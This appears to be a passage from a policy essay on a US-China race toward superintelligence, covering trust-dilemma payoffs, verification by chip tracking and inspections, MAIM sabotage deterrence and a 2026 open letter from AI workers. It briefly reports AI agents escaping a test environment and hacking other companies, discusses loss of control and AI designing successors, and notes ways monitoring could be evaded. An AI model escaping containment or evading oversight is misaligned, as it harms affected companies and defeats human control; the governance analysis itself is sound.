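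### If racing is dangerous too

The case for racing is based on the risk of holding back and leaves out the risk of racing. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that ASI would give a decisive military advantage, then argue that this is a reason not to race. A technology that could overpower a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A rival that anticipated the project would have reason to attack it. The few people who controlled the system could also use it to take power at home. Racing makes all three risks worse because it leaves less time for safety work and public oversight.

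They therefore model the situation as a "trust dilemma", in which both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and each races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. By Acharya and Ramsay's formula, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

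The earlier numerical example, in which being exploited was worth −19, is less encouraging. Lowering the value of mutual racing from 0 to −15 cut the trust needed only from 95 to 80 per cent. But loss of control would also hurt a state that raced alone. If that lowers the payoff for racing alone from 1 to −3, the trust needed falls to about 44 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that a state needs less trust to hold back when racing is more dangerous.

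Katzke and Futerman give another example, which shows how much the decision to build ASI depends on the probabilities. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. On these assumptions, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Two states in a trust dilemma can still fail to trust each other enough to hold back, and Rosato's argument gives a reason to expect that they will.

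But the danger of losing control also makes a government's intentions a weaker guide to whether it will race. Even a government that wants to dominate the world has no use for an AI system it can't control. If both governments thought ASI would probably escape control, each could expect the other to hold back without believing that it was benign. But each would need to know how the other judged the technical risk, which may be just as hard to find out as its intentions. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. Two well-informed governments could reach different conclusions from that evidence.

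Rendall and colleagues add that a race could make war more likely. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side might overestimate its chances of winning. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so both governments have another reason to care who controls the island. However, they doubt that either power would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looks harmless. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This support isn't entirely independent, because Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers.

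### Is China racing?

If Rosato is right that governments can rarely be confident that a rival means well, they should also be slow to conclude that it means harm. Many American writers are quick to conclude this about China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that "Beijing intends to cheat" on any AI agreement and that "the adversaries' intentions are clear". They point to China's record on trade agreements and to German and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They also argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down.

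By Rosato's standards, this is weak evidence. He accepts past conduct as a guide only when the leader, goals and circumstances are the same, and violations by other countries are even weaker evidence of China's plans. China would propose international controls whether it sincerely feared ASI or meant to cheat, so the proposal does little to show which is true. An intercepted order could prove hostile plans, but Dodge and Hochberg cite nothing like that about AI. Even without certainty that China would cheat, their policy of denying it advanced chips might be reasonable if cheating were likely and hard to detect.

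Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the claim of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from American-linked actors, many of them in the technology industry. But they also cite in their notes an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A government that wanted to race in secret would say little in public, so China's silence is only modest evidence that it isn't racing.

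American aims are more openly competitive. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. The Kroc Institute at Notre Dame reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American efforts to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it isn't racing consistently either. A country can also want a general lead in AI, or military uses for it, without trying to build ASI before anyone else.

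There is less direct evidence about what Chinese officials think about this. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's 2025 research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If officials in Beijing think the same way, they may also read American executives' essays as statements of national policy. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Such a call would alarm a Chinese planner even if no American official agreed with it.

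Each government may also misjudge the other's capabilities. Realists usually treat capabilities as easier to observe than intentions, but AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that states are deeply uncertain about what their competitors know. Its example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that was inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was detected in 2023. A government that has secretly stolen its rival's research may be much closer to catching up than it appears.

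Official talks have done little to settle these doubts. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China released a global action plan for AI in 2025 that called for international cooperation. But in June 2026 Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. In October, Rendall and colleagues still recommended that Chinese experts join existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step.

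Regular talks might help even if they produced no treaty. Private promises are easy to make, as Patell and Guest concede, but repeated meetings give each side new evidence of whether the other's aims are changing. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes a broader approach of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

Even if the two governments reached a sincere agreement, the companies that build the most advanced systems might have different plans. Ferguson describes one race among a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers. A company might race for profit while its government wanted to slow down, and a rival state watching the company's data centres grow could not easily tell whether the company or its government was behind the growth. Patell and Guest reply that governments can buy what companies build, and that rivals may assume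 close ties between companies and governments where few exist. Irfan's question about whose intentions count as the state's therefore matters in practice. A promise of restraint from Washington would do little to reassure Beijing unless Washington could also hold American companies to it.

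## What verification can and cannot replace

Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, whether a state is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can find out what a rival has and what it is doing, but not what it plans. Despite this limit, two states that distrust each other can make an agreement if each would learn of cheating early enough to respond. Rosato discounts membership of institutions as evidence of good intentions, but a state can gain from this kind of agreement even if it cannot infer its rival's intentions from the rival's decision to sign.

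### How early is early enough

The condition is:

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheater needs to gain a dangerous lead

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two states agree to stop training more powerful AI systems. A state that secretly resumed would need 12 months to gain a dangerous lead. Inspectors would need 5 months to notice, and the other state would then need 4 months to restart its own programme. It would be back in the race after 9 months, 3 months before the cheater gained that lead, so it could sign the agreement regardless of what it thought of its rival's intentions. If better algorithms cut the cheater's time to 8 months, the other state would be back a month too late, even though the inspectors worked just as well.

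Governments take time to respond partly because they have to decide what the evidence means. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes that an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty distinguished collecting information from judging how much a violation mattered and from having countermeasures ready.

Gan models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it could catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring that takes ten months to expose cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Gan's inputs come from a scenario, not measurements, but the catch-up time shrinks in any version where computing power keeps growing. A cap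 on chip production, which some proposals include, would make it shrink more slowly.

Gan also calculates how much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable. In the example, a state gets 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if both race. Both states would therefore rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it, which makes them hostile types in the sense used earlier. They can still keep an agreement, because a state caught cheating ends up in a race. If the chance of getting caught is p, the expected payoff from cheating is p + 3.2(1 − p), which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32 per cent, so catching one cheat in three would be enough to deter both states.

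But a state that would lose its independence if its rival cheated successfully will want to catch more than 32 per cent of cheats. Cutting the rival's chance of success from 68 to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example costs more than either state gains from the agreement. The detection rate needed also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 3.2, monitors would have to catch 83 per cent of cheats. So a government still needs some idea of what its rival wants, even though it doesn't need to believe its rival is benign.

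The two states can sustain the agreement for about 19 months at the costs Gan assumes, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China, includes a five-year pause.

### Three ways of checking

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), lists ten methods and sorts them by the cooperation they need. A government can search for hidden data centres by satellite or reward whistleblowers without asking anyone, but it needs its rival's consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Getting chips to report their location or use would require rules for chip makers. Later work examines in more detail how these methods would fit together and where they would fail.

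**Chip tracking** starts at the factory. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors would register each chip as it was made, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it arrived in a data centre they monitored. They would then use cameras and repeat visits to check that it stayed there. Servers around the world could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responded to their signals. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. Physical inspections are cruder, but governments could start them immediately.

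This doesn't find chips that companies have already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably do better. Plan A estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Missing 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million would still leave about 300,000 chips unaccounted for.

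**Data centre monitoring** checks what known chips are doing. The operator keeps a register of every computing job. Inspectors re-run a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust to see whether the results match. They also estimate the site's total computing, for instance from power meters. If the jobs they checked account for nearly all of it, too little remains for a forbidden training run.

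*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. A state would have to defeat every layer in use to cheat safely. But Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

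Monitors also have to know that a data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. A state could spread a training run across several of these smaller sites.

**Inspections of AI companies** would rely on people more than equipment. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to code, messages and records of computing jobs. They could start with the jobs that used the most computing power, check whether any were for prohibited research, and question the employees responsible. They could notice activity that a power meter can't detect, such as AI systems designing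 their own successors. They would not notice a secret project at another site, so somebody would still have to count the chips.

### Which limits better technology could remove

In a 2026 paper for NIPP, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison with arms control. They think treating AI as a class of weapons to count and cap is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories and talent. They are right that nobody can count AI systems as inspectors count missiles. Anyone who has a model can copy it, and the same chips can run a chatbot or plan a cyberattack. But inspectors can count chips and chip factories, because they are physical objects.

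Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem, because it makes it possible to cheat with fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could still track new chips and monitor known sites as the number of chips needed falls. The search for hidden sites fails first, since a small cluster could be in any of a great many ordinary buildings. That is one reason to restrict research as well as chips, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes.

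Research is even harder to police. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher discusses a finding that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to spot. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, few enough to interview. However, AI systems may be doing most of the research by the time governments sign an agreement, and they are easier to copy and hide than people are.

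Inspection can also expose secrets, because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may see enough to copy a rival's methods. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that this kind of risk helps explain why arms control is rare, but leaves the risk out of the model's monitoring costs. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, so inspectors would give away little. Their argument is more convincing for American companies than for Chinese ones, which are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, China would give up more than the United States by admitting inspectors, and would have less reason to agree.

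Better technology could ease several of these problems. Tamper-proof devices might confirm that a computing job was permitted without revealing its code, and cheaper monitoring would let an agreement last longer. But it may remain impossible to find every cluster of eight chips.

Rosato points out that intentions change, so no device can verify how a state will use its AI systems in the future. Even if inspectors correctly certified every AI system in a country as lawful, a new leader could use one of them for cyberattacks the next day.

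Such a change of plan is dangerous when the cheater can act before the rival can respond. A leader who first has to build a more powerful system gives the rival time to respond, and one who openly leaves the agreement gives immediate warning. But if the dangerous system already exists, the cheater needs almost no time, and no inspection is fast enough. So an agreement can cope with changing intentions only if it keeps both states some distance from dangerous capabilities. An agreement that let them have such systems and restricted only their use would depend on trust again. Rosato doesn't make this argument about AI, but it follows from his premise about future intentions.

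### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to manage without trust in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state watches the other's AI projects and is ready to sabotage any that come too close to superintelligence, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes. This threat is meant to deter both states from making a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

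Neither state has to believe the other is benign, but the timing condition still applies, and the response is sabotage. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to meet this condition. Chips and data centres are visible, but progress can also come from new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it. Many dispersed laboratories are hard to watch, and a rival can't easily tell whether a spy is monitoring its progress or stealing its research.

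A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. If American spies missed a new model design, the United States might fail to act until it was too late. Each government might also strike first because it expected the other to.

Mazarr objects that the threat isn't credible, because a government that carried it out would risk war with a nuclear-armed state over research that might fail. A threat of cyberattack is more credible because a cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but the project may recover from it.

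Hendrycks and Khoja defend deterrence as the best option available, so critics need to show not only that it is risky but that something else would work better. Khoja's later article with Choussat bears on both Arnold's and Mazarr's objections, though it isn't a reply to either. Inspectors inside AI companies could see progress in algorithms that satellites can't. If a state refused to admit inspectors or expelled them, its rival would be warned and could respond with something less drastic than missiles. Choussat and Khoja suggest export controls, disrupting key suppliers, corrupting training data, or attacking chips with malware like Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. These threats are more credible than a missile strike, though it is less clear that they would stop a determined government.

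### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Most technical tools for verification don't yet exist in a form that governments could rely on. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

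The signatories asked Washington to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their explanation that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

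President Trump's best-known response was to a later and stronger appeal, made in September, when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees leadership in AI as central to the competition with China. That is a reason not to slow down alone, but a much weaker reason not to develop verification tools, which would let the United States check whether China was slowing down too.

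In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former czar, said product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline AI companies. But lawsuits in American courts would not show Washington what Chinese laboratories were doing.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can stop. This doesn't address the signatories' complaint that no company wants to stop alone. But he also called talks with China about AI essential and thought they could help avoid shared risks, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026).

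The administration has already shown that it can restrain American companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model. Washington could use similar powers to hold its companies to an agreement with Beijing, although China would still want to verify their compliance itself.
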